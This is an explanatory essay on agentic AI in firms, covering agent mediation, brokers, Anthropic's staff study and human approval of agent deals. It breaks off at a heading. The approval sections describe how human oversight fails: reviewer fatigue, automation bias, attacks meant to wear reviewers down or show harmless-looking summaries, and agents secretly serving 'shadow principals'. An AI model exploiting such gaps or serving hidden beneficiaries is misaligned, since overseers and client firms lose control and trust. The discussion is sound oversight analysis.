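Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, see the choice of agent as a game that firms play before their agents ever meet. They propose that a mediator, such as the platform where the agents trade, should influence that choice. In one of their invented examples, two firms are about to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell gives the first firm's payoff and then the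 second's:

| | First: strong | First: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Second: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Second: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Second: strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Second: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first firm does better with the cheap model whatever the second firm picks, and the second firm always does best with the cheap model and the tool. They therefore end up in the bottom right corner with 3.90 each, although both would earn more with strong models and no tool. If the platform bans the tool, both firms still choose cheap models, but their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The first firm earns 0.72 more and the second 0.05 less, so the second has a reason to oppose the ban.

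A mediator can also get firms to choose differently by paying them, or by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose one firm wants its agents to negotiate in ordinary language and the other prefers fixed forms, but both lose if they pick different formats. The mediator can promise a bonus to a firm that chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. If the bonus is large enough, ordinary language becomes the best choice for both firms, and the mediator owes nothing because both choose it.

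Madmon and Tennenholtz tested the idea using published results of bargaining between 13 real models. If each side picked the best model for itself, one would use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised their combined gain by 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for firms that followed the advice, raised it by 30%, and the vouchers cost about a tenth of the original gain. These models are all well out of date, so the figures show only that the choice of agents can matter this much.

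The first of those remedies also has risks. The researchers had to exclude one old Gemini model from the list, because with it both sides could have settled on a pairing that left them worse off than having no restriction. A platform that gets its list slightly wrong could therefore do harm. A market also needs models from different companies to keep errors independent, and a rule that everyone must use one company's models would prevent that. The platform most able to impose such a rule may also sell the models.

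## What happens to the people who pass on information and broker deals?

The simulated markets contained no brokers, buyers or middle managers. Real firms employ many of them, partly because it takes too much time for everyone to keep in touch with everyone else. If the food firm has 20 office staff and every pair has to stay in touch, that makes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If 19 of them report to the twentieth, a relay who passes on whatever the others need, only 19 pairs have to talk. The firm has to pay the relay's salary, and she may leave details out of her summaries, but the other 19 can get on with their work.

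In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a chief executive agent hired other agents to build things such as games. Early in training, every specialist typically reported to the chief executive. Later, the chief executive typically hired a lead developer, who built a first version for the others to extend. The work of relaying information may therefore continue even if people no longer do it. Whether people keep this work depends on why firms needed them to do it.

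### Passing hard questions upward

One reason is that expert time is scarce. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, argued that because learning is costly, it would be wasteful to teach every worker to solve every problem. Workers instead learn to handle the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. This makes sense as long as it is hard to tell who can solve a given problem. If a buyer could easily tell that his question was about allergen law, he would send it straight to the food lawyer without needing a supervisor to sort it first.

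Suppose each of the food firm's buyers meets ten questions a week that he can't answer, and the purchasing manager spends an average of 15 minutes on each. He takes up two and a half hours of her time, so in a 40-hour week she can support 16 buyers. An agent could change that number in several ways:

| What the agent does | Manager's time per buyer | Buyers she can support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 hours | 16 |
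| Collects the papers, so each question takes half as long | 1.25 hours | 32 |
| Answers eight of the ten, chosen at random | 0.5 hours | 80 |
| Answers the eight easiest, leaving two that take an hour each | 2 hours | 20 |

The firm needs fewer managers in each case, but the saving is smallest in the last row, which is probably the most realistic case for an agent that answers questions.

The effect on the buyers is less clear. If they can ask the manager questions more easily, the firm can train them less and rely more on her, but if they can acquire knowledge more easily, they can solve more problems without her. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) showed in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* that these two changes have opposite effects on how firms organise work and how unequal wages are. An agent causes both changes, so the theory doesn't determine the net effect.

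*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a narrower case, in which an AI system replaces the specialist who answers workers' questions. The firm then does best with workers who know less. For a given wage and cost of training, the amount they still need to know is proportional to

*t* + *h* × *c*

where *t* is the time it takes to check an answer, *h* is the share of answers that are false, and *c* is the extra time that each false answer costs. If a check takes 6 minutes, one answer in ten is false and a false answer costs an hour, the sum is 12 minutes. Halving the error rate brings it down to 9 minutes, and the buyers can then know a quarter less.

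The number of questions the system can answer doesn't appear in the formula because, for each question, the firm compares only the cost of teaching buyers the answer with the cost of checking the system's answer. But the formula assumes that checking takes the same time however little a buyer knows. A buyer who has never learned about board grades will probably take longer to spot a wrong grade, or miss it.

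### Standing between groups that don't talk

A purchasing manager may be glad if people stop asking questions, but a broker's income depends on knowing things that other people don't. The sociologist Ronald Burt argued in his 1992 book *Structural Holes* that people gain by linking groups that have little contact with each other. He called the gap between two such groups a structural hole. Someone who links the groups hears news from each side before the other does, can bring ideas that are routine in one group to the other, where they are new, and has some control over what each side learns.

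Suppose a packaging broker knows that a printer will have an idle press in January and that a small food firm needs 100,000 cartons then. She introduces them and earns a cent a carton, or $1,000. If the firm's agent can ask fifty printers about spare capacity for a few dollars, nobody will pay $1,000 for that information. But a press operator has told her that the press is idle because it keeps jamming, and the printer's agent is unlikely to mention that.

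On Burt's account, a broker's future therefore depends on the gap between the two sides rather than on the price of sending a message. If agents connect the sides completely, she has nothing left to sell. She keeps her advantage if rivalry or distrust still divides them, or if she knows things that nobody writes down. The gain from connecting them can also go to whoever runs the agents, such as a marketplace that decides which offers each side sees. Unlike an overworked manager, a broker has a reason to keep what she knows out of any system an agent can read.

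A firm can give its agents access to all its own records, but not to its supplier's. If both theories are right, people who carry messages within a firm should lose that work sooner than people who deal with outsiders.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic uses agents in most of its own work and published a study of the results in October 2026. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* in Financial Express.

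The researchers combined employment and AI-usage records with surveys, calendars, internal messages, hiring decisions and 17 interviews. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, they assumed that people work 40 hours a week and counted agent hours by adding up the running time of every agent and every helper it started, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. An employee who keeps six agents running in parallel throughout those 40 hours would therefore have a ratio of six agent hours to one human hour, regardless of how much useful work the agents do.

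Agents also write far more than people can read. The researchers estimated how long it would take an employee to read a week of output from his or her agents at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
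| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading the full record of what agents did would take non-technical staff as a whole about half the working week. Nobody needs to read all of it. An accountant, for example, can skip most of the steps an agent took to match an invoice to an order. But she has to decide what to skip without having read it, or let another agent decide.

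Wilmers and colleagues use the word "meta-work" for directing and monitoring agents, for example by writing their instructions or building tools that show what the agents are doing. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time. That would be a much bigger claim, because employees also do work that doesn't involve Claude.

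Much of this meta-work is relaying information. One engineer complained that the agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same tone, like children who sound equally desperate about a juice box and a bleeding finger. A good secretary would put the serious problems through first. Some employees have tried using another agent to sort the requests.

People are also talking to each other more. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Among technical staff who don't manage anyone, the rise is 16%. Part of the increase is because the company tripled in size in a year, and a larger firm has more people to keep informed.

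The changes in hiring roughly fit the prediction that internal relays lose work first. Administrative departments grew little as agents took over scheduling, email and the review of purchase requests. Administrative staff moved towards coordination and strategic support. The number of product managers, who typically tell engineers what customers want, fell relative to engineers, to one for every seventeen. Sales and recruitment, whose staff spend much of their time with outsiders, grew faster than the technical departments. But a company with fast-growing sales would hire salespeople anyway, so this only weakly supports the theories.

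### What one AI company can show about others

This study depended on a company's calendars and agent logs, which outsiders can't see and which let the researchers follow the same people over time. They compared 192 engineers who began using coding agents with 74 who didn't, and the adopters' code output rose sharply afterwards. But engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those with the most ambitious projects may have had the most reason to. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more value to the company.

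Anthropic is growing, which makes it a poor place to look for job losses. Last spring, one of its product design teams began leaving short website texts to AI and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. A company with flat sales would have fewer new jobs to offer. Anthropic's staff also feel pressure to use Claude for everything, as one of them put it, so their heavy use partly reflects what the company expects.

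The company also has an interest in the results because it sells the agents. Bot Mutiny relays the *Guardian*'s report that the company could list its shares as early as November and that outside researchers question the motives behind the study. Two of the four authors are Anthropic economists, and the others work at MIT Sloan and the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The claims about higher output deserve the most suspicion because they help to sell Claude. Anthropic has a less obvious interest in reporting that its agents produce more than anyone can read, though it could benefit if it plans to sell a remedy.

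The study cautions that other firms can't copy many of Anthropic's practices. It is best read as an account of what can happen when a rich, fast-growing company uses agents for almost everything.

### Managers and brokers elsewhere

The broadest evidence on managers is a 2025 study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 US public companies. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) reports their finding that firms reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. Because the study dates from 2025, it must mostly reflect older kinds of AI, so it provides little evidence about agents that negotiate or pass on requests.

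*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* also gives a reason why the flattening might stop. Suppose a manager spends four hours a week on each person who reports to her, three on routine updates and one on decisions that need her judgement. In a 40-hour week she can manage ten people. If agents take over all the updates, she can manage forty, but better agents won't raise that number, because each person still needs an hour of her judgement. The older theory had no such minimum, so the number could keep rising as communication got easier.

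*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) argues that middle managers are the most likely to be replaced. Replacing people at the top saves a firm the most because their pay is highest, but it is also the least feasible. In the paper's example, these two pressures balance in the middle, where replacing a layer of 16 managers saves $1.66 million a year. The remaining senior managers then take over the coordination with help from AI. The numbers are illustrative, and different ones could move the balance point up or down the hierarchy.

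Payroll data don't yet show experienced people losing their jobs in large numbers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Most middle managers are experienced, so if large numbers of managers in those occupations had lost their jobs, the records should have shown it. But the records end before the newest agents arrived, and they don't separate people who relay information from people who do other work.

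In July 2026, Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic who co-wrote its employment study, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market overall. Fortune (2026) notes that unemployment was 4.2% in June, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. But occupations such as insurance broker or purchasing manager can shrink without noticeably changing the national rate, because they employ too few people.

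Claims about how agents affect brokers are mostly forecasts. In LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Ben Manning, who co-wrote *The Coasean Singularity?*, suggests that agents could lower demand for apartment brokers. An agent could plausibly match a broker on cost, expertise and experience. It would be harder for an agent to match a broker who hears that a tenant is moving out before the landlord has advertised the apartment, which is the kind of advantage Burt had in mind.

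### Gone, at the edges, or in between

Tasks seem to be disappearing faster than the jobs of the people who did them. Anthropic's employees spend more time in meetings than before, and many now relay information between agents and colleagues. Business Today also reports that Anthropic's managers now make twice as many changes to the company's code as before, so some of them have gone back to doing the work they used to supervise. Still, some people expect those who pass on information to disappear, and the thinner management layers, the slow growth of administrative teams and the scarcity of product managers all support that view.

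Others expect people's part in a job to shrink to stating the aims at the start and settling exceptions at the end. The food firm's buyer would explain what the carton must withstand, then hear nothing until two departments disagreed about the delivery date. Anthropic's hiring is consistent with this view, since its managers increasingly look for judgement and the ability to work independently. Its agent logs are less consistent with it, because about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. This suggests that people are still involved between the start and the end.

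That 80% can mislead, however, because an agent that works for an hour, asks a one-word question and waits four hours for the reply has also spent 80% of its time waiting. The figure also leaves out agents that run unattended, since it covers only sessions that an employee was directing. People may already be involved only at the start and end of routine jobs, while still taking part midway through difficult ones.

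People may also stay between agents because the agents' systems don't connect. The printer's agent puts its quote on the printer's customer website, but the food firm's agent can't log in there, so the buyer copies the quote from the website to the food firm's agent. We can't judge from Anthropic's study how common this is, because its agents mostly work inside one company that can give them access to whatever they need. Some people will probably do this work between firms for a while, because today's protocols have gaps and some platforms block outside agents.

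In an earlier analysis of how people use Claude, Anthropic estimated what would remain of various occupations without the tasks Claude already helps with. Human travel agents would lose the complex planning and keep the routine ticket purchases. The estimate is based on what people ask Claude to do, not on changes in employment. Payment protocols are meant to let AI agents buy the tickets too, which would leave human travel agents with little work. Once two firms connect their systems, a person who copied information between them has no expertise to fall back on, unless she also noticed when something looked wrong.

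For now, the move to the edges seems to best describe work inside a firm that controls its own systems, and copying is a plausible stopgap between firms. The jobs most likely to disappear altogether are those that consisted only of passing on information both sides were willing to share.

### What a message leaves out

Many people who pass on information do it badly. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) studied how managers and workers imagine an agent that stands in for a manager. Participants described middle managers as conduits for orders from above and feedback from below. They hoped an agent would be more impartial, because people's biases, misunderstandings and embarrassment affect what they pass on. None of the participants had worked with such an agent, and they may have underrated tact. For example, if a production manager calls a printer's cartons rubbish, a sensible buyer tells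 the printer that the glue needs attention.

A person who passes on information can also notice when two requests conflict. A buyer who gets incompatible orders from finance and production will ask them about it. A firm that replaces the buyer with AI agents can keep this check by sending both requests to one agent, but only if someone realises that the buyer was doing it, and the check probably isn't in the buyer's job description.

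Informal knowledge is harder to keep, because agents can use only what someone has recorded. The Anthropic study describes private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Recording more conversations would give the agents more information, but the press operator who mentioned the jamming to a broker over lunch would keep quiet if he thought his employer might read the transcript.

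Trust between firms can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose the food firm's agent finds a new printer that charges half a cent less per carton, which saves $500 on each order. About once every ten orders, the firm runs short and the old printer fits in a rush job, which saves the firm $6,000. These favours are worth an average of $600 an order, so the firm should stay with the old printer. But the agent's quotes show only the $500 saving. The favours depend on the sales representative's goodwill, and only the buyer remembers what they were worth. The firm could tell its agent about them, but if the agent asks fifty printers for quotes every month, the old printer has less reason to expect another order and so less reason to do another favour.

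The training of juniors may be the largest loss. At Anthropic, the junior share fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires after early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. The company was growing so fast that the number of juniors may still have risen. But about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI, and the payroll data show a decline among young workers well beyond Anthropic.

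Juniors who do get hired may learn less from their colleagues. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports concerns about fading skills and less collaboration. The engineers now often ask Claude questions they once took to a colleague. People acquire much of their knowledge by asking someone who then explains more than they asked. Garicano's model omits this kind of learning because it treats knowledge as something a firm can buy, so in the model the switch to Claude is pure gain because it frees the expert's time.

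Hochstein, a software engineer, points out that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors. Each firm may foresee this and still not hire them. Suppose it costs the food firm $60,000 more to train a junior buyer than to give the same work to agents, and the training makes him worth an extra $100,000 to whoever employs him later. If there is an even chance that he leaves for a competitor as soon as he is trained, the firm can expect to gain at most $50,000 from training him, so it doesn't hire him. Like the other firms, it plans to recruit an experienced buyer from another firm when it needs one.

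Anthropic tracks which of its jobs are at risk and moves people out of them, but Wilmers and colleagues concede that this does not directly fix the slowdown in junior hiring. They call on governments to provide retraining and income support. Income support would help people who can't find a first job, but it wouldn't teach them skills such as purchasing.

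## When should a human approve what agents agree?

Suppose the food firm's agents now buy its ingredients, labels, haulage and cleaning as well as its cartons, and propose 600 commitments a day. The finance manager needs two minutes to review one, so she can cover 240 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing all 600 would take two and a half people. The firm can hire more reviewers or decide which commitments a person needs to see.

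### Five ways to involve a person

The table assumes that each commitment takes ten steps, that the finance manager spends 20 seconds on a step, and that one commitment in ten is worth more than $5,000.

| What she reviews | Reviews a day | Time a day | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 6,000 | 33 hours | Whatever she waves through |
| Every final commitment | 600 | 20 hours | Secrets the agent revealed while bargaining |
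| Commitments over $5,000 | 60 | 2 hours | Small orders that can do great harm |
| A random 5%, afterwards | 30 | 1 hour | Each bad deal, though she may prevent the next |
| Only the limits, in advance | None | Time to write and update them | Bad deals within the limits |

The firm can combine these, and it can also let the finance manager do more than approve or reject an order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's software for building agents. In one, a person confirms a proposed action. In the other, the agent hands back control so that the person can change the details or add information first. With the second option, if the order has an afternoon delivery, she can change it to the morning instead of sending the whole order back.

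### When is a review worth its cost?

A review saves money only if the deal is bad, the reviewer notices, and the mistake would have cost something. So the firm should review a deal when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

where *p* is the chance that the deal is bad, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *r* is the cost of the review. If the finance manager's time costs $60 an hour, a two-minute review costs $2. With a 1% chance of a bad deal, a 70% chance of catching it and a loss of $500, the expected saving is $3.50, so the review pays. With a loss of $200, the saving is $1.40 and it doesn't. The break-even loss is about $286.

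The loss from a mistake can be much smaller or larger than the price of the order. If the firm overpays by a cent on 100,000 cartons, it loses $1,000 on a $27,000 order. If it prints the wrong allergen list on $300 worth of labels, it may have to recall the cereal. If the finance manager had to approve only orders above $5,000, the cartons would be reviewed but the labels would not. Microsoft has proposed escalating only actions that are uncertain or have a large impact, which is closer to the rule. The food firm could then require approval for any order that involves a new supplier or a change to the printed text.

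The chance of a bad deal should also be the chance left after the automatic checks. If ordinary code already rejects any carton price above 28 cents, the finance manager adds nothing by checking that limit again.

### Where the rule fails

The rule is little help with rare disasters, because nobody knows their probability. Say a recall would cost $10 million. If one commitment in a million leads to a recall, a review saves $7 on average and the firm should review everything, but if it is one in ten million, a review saves 70 cents and the firm should review nothing. At 600 commitments a day, the firm makes about 150,000 a year. It would probably get through a year without a recall at either rate (an 86% chance at the higher rate and 98.5% at the lower), so it can't tell from its own records which rate is right. The rule also uses average losses, which give no extra weight to a small chance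 of bankruptcy. The firm would do better to require a review of every change to the allergen text, whatever the calculation gives.

The rule also fails when one fault affects many deals. Suppose an agent misreads a delivery term in 1% of orders, and each mistake costs $200. By the rule, no single order is worth reviewing, yet the firm loses $1,200 a day. If the finance manager checks 30 random orders a day, at a cost of $60, she has about a 19% chance each day of finding the fault. On average she finds it in about five days, and the firm can then correct the agent. But if she doesn't know that "coated" has two meanings, she will approve the wrong board every time she checks an order.

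Finally, the rule treats the chance of catching a bad deal as fixed, when it probably falls as reviews pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two programs that decide which actions to send to a human reviewer, one sending five a day and the other 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second program's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action gets through.

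In the earlier example, each deal has a 1% chance of a $500 loss. If the finance manager reviews 60 deals a day and catches 70% of the bad ones, she saves $210 a day on average, at a cost of $120. If she reviews 240 and her catch rate falls to 30%, she saves $360 at a cost of $480. She catches more bad deals, but the firm goes from gaining $90 a day to losing $120. An attacker could also exploit her fatigue. The Singapore report cites Google DeepMind research on potential attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

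### How much do reviewers catch?

The best measurement of how well people catch dangerous actions when asked for approval comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running commands unless the user changed the settings. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

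If the finance manager caught 13.6% of bad deals instead of 70%, a $2 review would be worth its cost only when the possible loss was above about $1,470. If the manager caught 5%, the loss would have to be above $4,000.

An automatic AI check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. On this evidence, a human who approves every step adds almost nothing to a good automatic check. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. A firm would also need to know how often the check stops harmless orders, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe,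 but he wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's safety claims, especially about prompt injection. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do harm.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers with this bias stop forming their own understanding of the task and so miss errors. Sending the finance manager fewer orders would reduce her fatigue, but she might still assume that the agent had checked the allergen list. The paper also warns that reviewers can eventually lose the skills they need, and that these problems can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

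A prompt may also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.) A purchasing system also leaves out too much if its prompt to the finance manager shows only "order 4471, $27,000". It could instead show her what has changed since the last order, such as a different grade of board.

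People seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a single action. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Neither figure proves much alone, because most commands are harmless and plans may need more correction. But a plan gives a person something to disagree with. The finance manager may have little to say about one lorry booking, but she can judge a proposal to move all the firm's haulage to a cheaper carrier.

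### Watching and stepping in

Many experienced users stop approving each action and instead interrupt the agent when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users.

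Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible, but users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. When they stop approving each step, the interruption rate would rise even if they were no more attentive. Interruptions also don't always catch a mistake. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

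People also appeared to be less involved in harder work, with some role in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex across Anthropic's business customers. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. The percentages come from Claude's classification of the records, and Anthropic can't see every check its customers make.

The habit of stepping in may not transfer well to purchasing. Only 0.8% of the actions in the study seemed irreversible, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The food firm can't cancel an order so easily once the printer has accepted it and cut the board. To supervise its agents this way, the firm needs a delay before an agreement takes effect.

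### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

Human approval can also make a deal worse, if the person replaces a good proposal with a poorer one. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 243 people who played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips, and only that player knew what each colour was worth to them. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined. The game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on their gains.

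Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change before submitting it. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also act alone on any turn. Afterwards, they said which assistant they would choose for another game, and 21% chose none.

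| Help available | Players who would choose it | Group's share of the possible gain, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 0.6 points higher |
| Coach | 15% | 2.6 points higher |
| Delegate | 19% | 8.4 points higher |

The players preferred the adviser, but the groups did best when they could use the delegate. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control". The delegate's lead is uncertain, though, because its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI, who got 53.7% of the possible gain, also came from an earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

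Players who had access to the delegate but never let it make an offer gained more than those who used it. They each got an average of 21.8% of their group's possible gain, compared with 20.1% for the delegate's users and 17.9% for people in the games without AI. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' better offers benefited everyone in the game, but acknowledge that the players who chose to make their own offers may have been stronger to begin with.

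The experiment is better evidence that people like to keep a veto than that using it costs them money. The researchers blame the adviser's poor results on a "human filter", meaning that players ignored good advice or made it more cautious. Some did, but players who asked for an offer submitted it unchanged 71% of the time, and the accepted trades that began with the adviser created almost as much joint gain (3.20) as the delegate's (3.29). The difference was larger in trades that players proposed without help, which created 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games. An approval step can't easily explain that gap, because players weren't approving an AI's proposal in those trades. Players also had only 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the model, which left less time to consider its advice.

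One of the paper's suggestions is a veto window, in which the agent makes the deal but holds it for a set time so that a person can cancel it. For example, the food firm's agents could hold the day's orders until four o'clock, and the finance manager could check whichever ones she liked without holding up the rest. The suppliers would have to accept that an agreement might still be cancelled, and orders would go ahead unchecked if she was away. If she felt obliged to check every order, she would be back to 20 hours of reviews.

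### Passing authority down a chain

The finance manager's consent covers what her own agent does, but she can't sensibly inspect every agent in a chain that runs through the packaging specialist and the printer to the carrier. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for how authority passes down such a chain and how responsibility passes back up. Their framework is conceptual, and they don't test it.

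Under these rules, each agent passes on less authority than it has. Suppose the food firm's agent may spend $28,000 on cartons and read all the firm's artwork. It lets the specialist's agent place one order with one of three printers and read one design. The carrier's agent receives only the delivery address and permission to book one lorry for up to $600. If someone tricks the carrier's agent, the firm can lose at most $600 on the booking. Another rule limits which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent may use a permission well but judge poorly who else should have it. If an agent's record suddenly worsens, software cancels its permissions along the whole chain.

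Each agent is responsible for the whole task it accepted, including the parts it delegated. The printer's agent checks the carrier's work and sends a signed report up the chain. The specialist's agent checks the printer's work and confirms that the printer verified the carrier's. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until someone can verify each piece. "Deliver 100,000 cartons of this board by 1 March" is much easier to check than "arrange suitable packaging".

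In a long chain, responsibility can still become unclear. At set points the researchers call liability firebreaks, an agent must therefore either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority. The first option spares the finance manager a decision, but only if a firm backs the agent's promise. If most agents choose the second, she will have another queue of requests.

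### What agents might learn from lawyers

The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) reports on Anthropic's talks with law firms, which are partly about how often an agent should seek human guidance. NDTV Profit's summary of the report, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, says the company also wants to know how lawyers serve their clients while respecting a fair outcome, and how an agent can judge the reliability of other agents without growing ever more suspicious. One idea is a digitally signed document that records the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow, much like the mandates in payment protocols. The report is based on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

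A lawyer may bargain for hours without calling her client, but she normally takes a settlement offer back for the client to decide. This approval of the final commitment works because a client has few cases. If an agent sought approval for all 600 of the food firm's commitments, the finance manager couldn't keep up. Good lawyers also call when the other side proposes something the client has never considered, and the firm could more easily copy that habit. If the printer's agent offers a lower price for a delivery three weeks later, the food firm's agent should ask, unless someone has already told it what a delay would cost.

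Claude Code already stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation. It isn't clear how many of these questions were worth asking, or how often it should have stopped but didn't.

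### Keeping approval from becoming a formality

There is fairly strong evidence that approval becomes a formality when people have to approve small steps all day. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity told the American government that this is a central weakness of approval prompts. There is less evidence that people keep real control when they are asked for only a few well-chosen approvals. People reject many plans and interrupt agents when something bothers them, which shows that they are paying attention but not that they catch the errors that matter. Nobody seems to have tested how many bad contracts a purchasing manager would catch if she saw only the twenty riskiest each day.

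The food firm could run that test itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. The firm could add 20 faulty orders over a month and have software block any that the reviewer approves. If she catches 14, her catch rate is 70%, although with so few orders the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%. The firm can then use the measured rate in its review rule instead of a guess. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks and keeping approval away from anyone who gains from it. For example, a buyer whose bonus depends on savings shouldn't approve the cheapest board.

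Suppose the finance manager spends ten minutes on each of the 20 riskiest commitments and two minutes on each of 30 random ones afterwards. That takes four hours and twenty minutes, and code enforces her limits on the rest. She now has time to call the production manager about an unfamiliar board. Tomašev and colleagues would also deliberately make important decisions take more effort, for example by requiring her to write down her reasons. They suggest occasionally giving people work that an agent could do, to maintain their skills. A finance manager who places a carton order herself every few months will probably be better at spotting a strange one.

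They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control over the outcome is there mainly to take the blame. The finance manager would be in that position if she had to sign 600 orders a day, or if her employer punished her for every delay she caused. If she misses most of the planted errors, the firm should give her fewer orders to review or better information about them before it relies on her signature again.

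## Who is bound when an agent makes a deal?

When the finance manager signs a mandate for an order of cartons, the food firm has to pay for what its agent buys within the mandate's limits. The agent isn't a person in law, so it can't own money, owe a duty or be sued.

Lawyers use the word "agent" for a human representative. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law that courts often follow, describes a relationship in which one person consents to act for another and under the other's control. The representative owes that person loyalty and care. If a firm's buyer takes a secret commission from a printer, the firm can sue him for it. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

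If an agent owes no duty of loyalty to the firm using it, the firm has less protection when the agent secretly serves a developer, platform or advertiser. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call these hidden beneficiaries "shadow principals". If the food firm's agent favours the marketplace that supplied it, the firm needs a claim against that marketplace. Whether it has one may depend largely on the terms of service.

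### How a program can commit a firm

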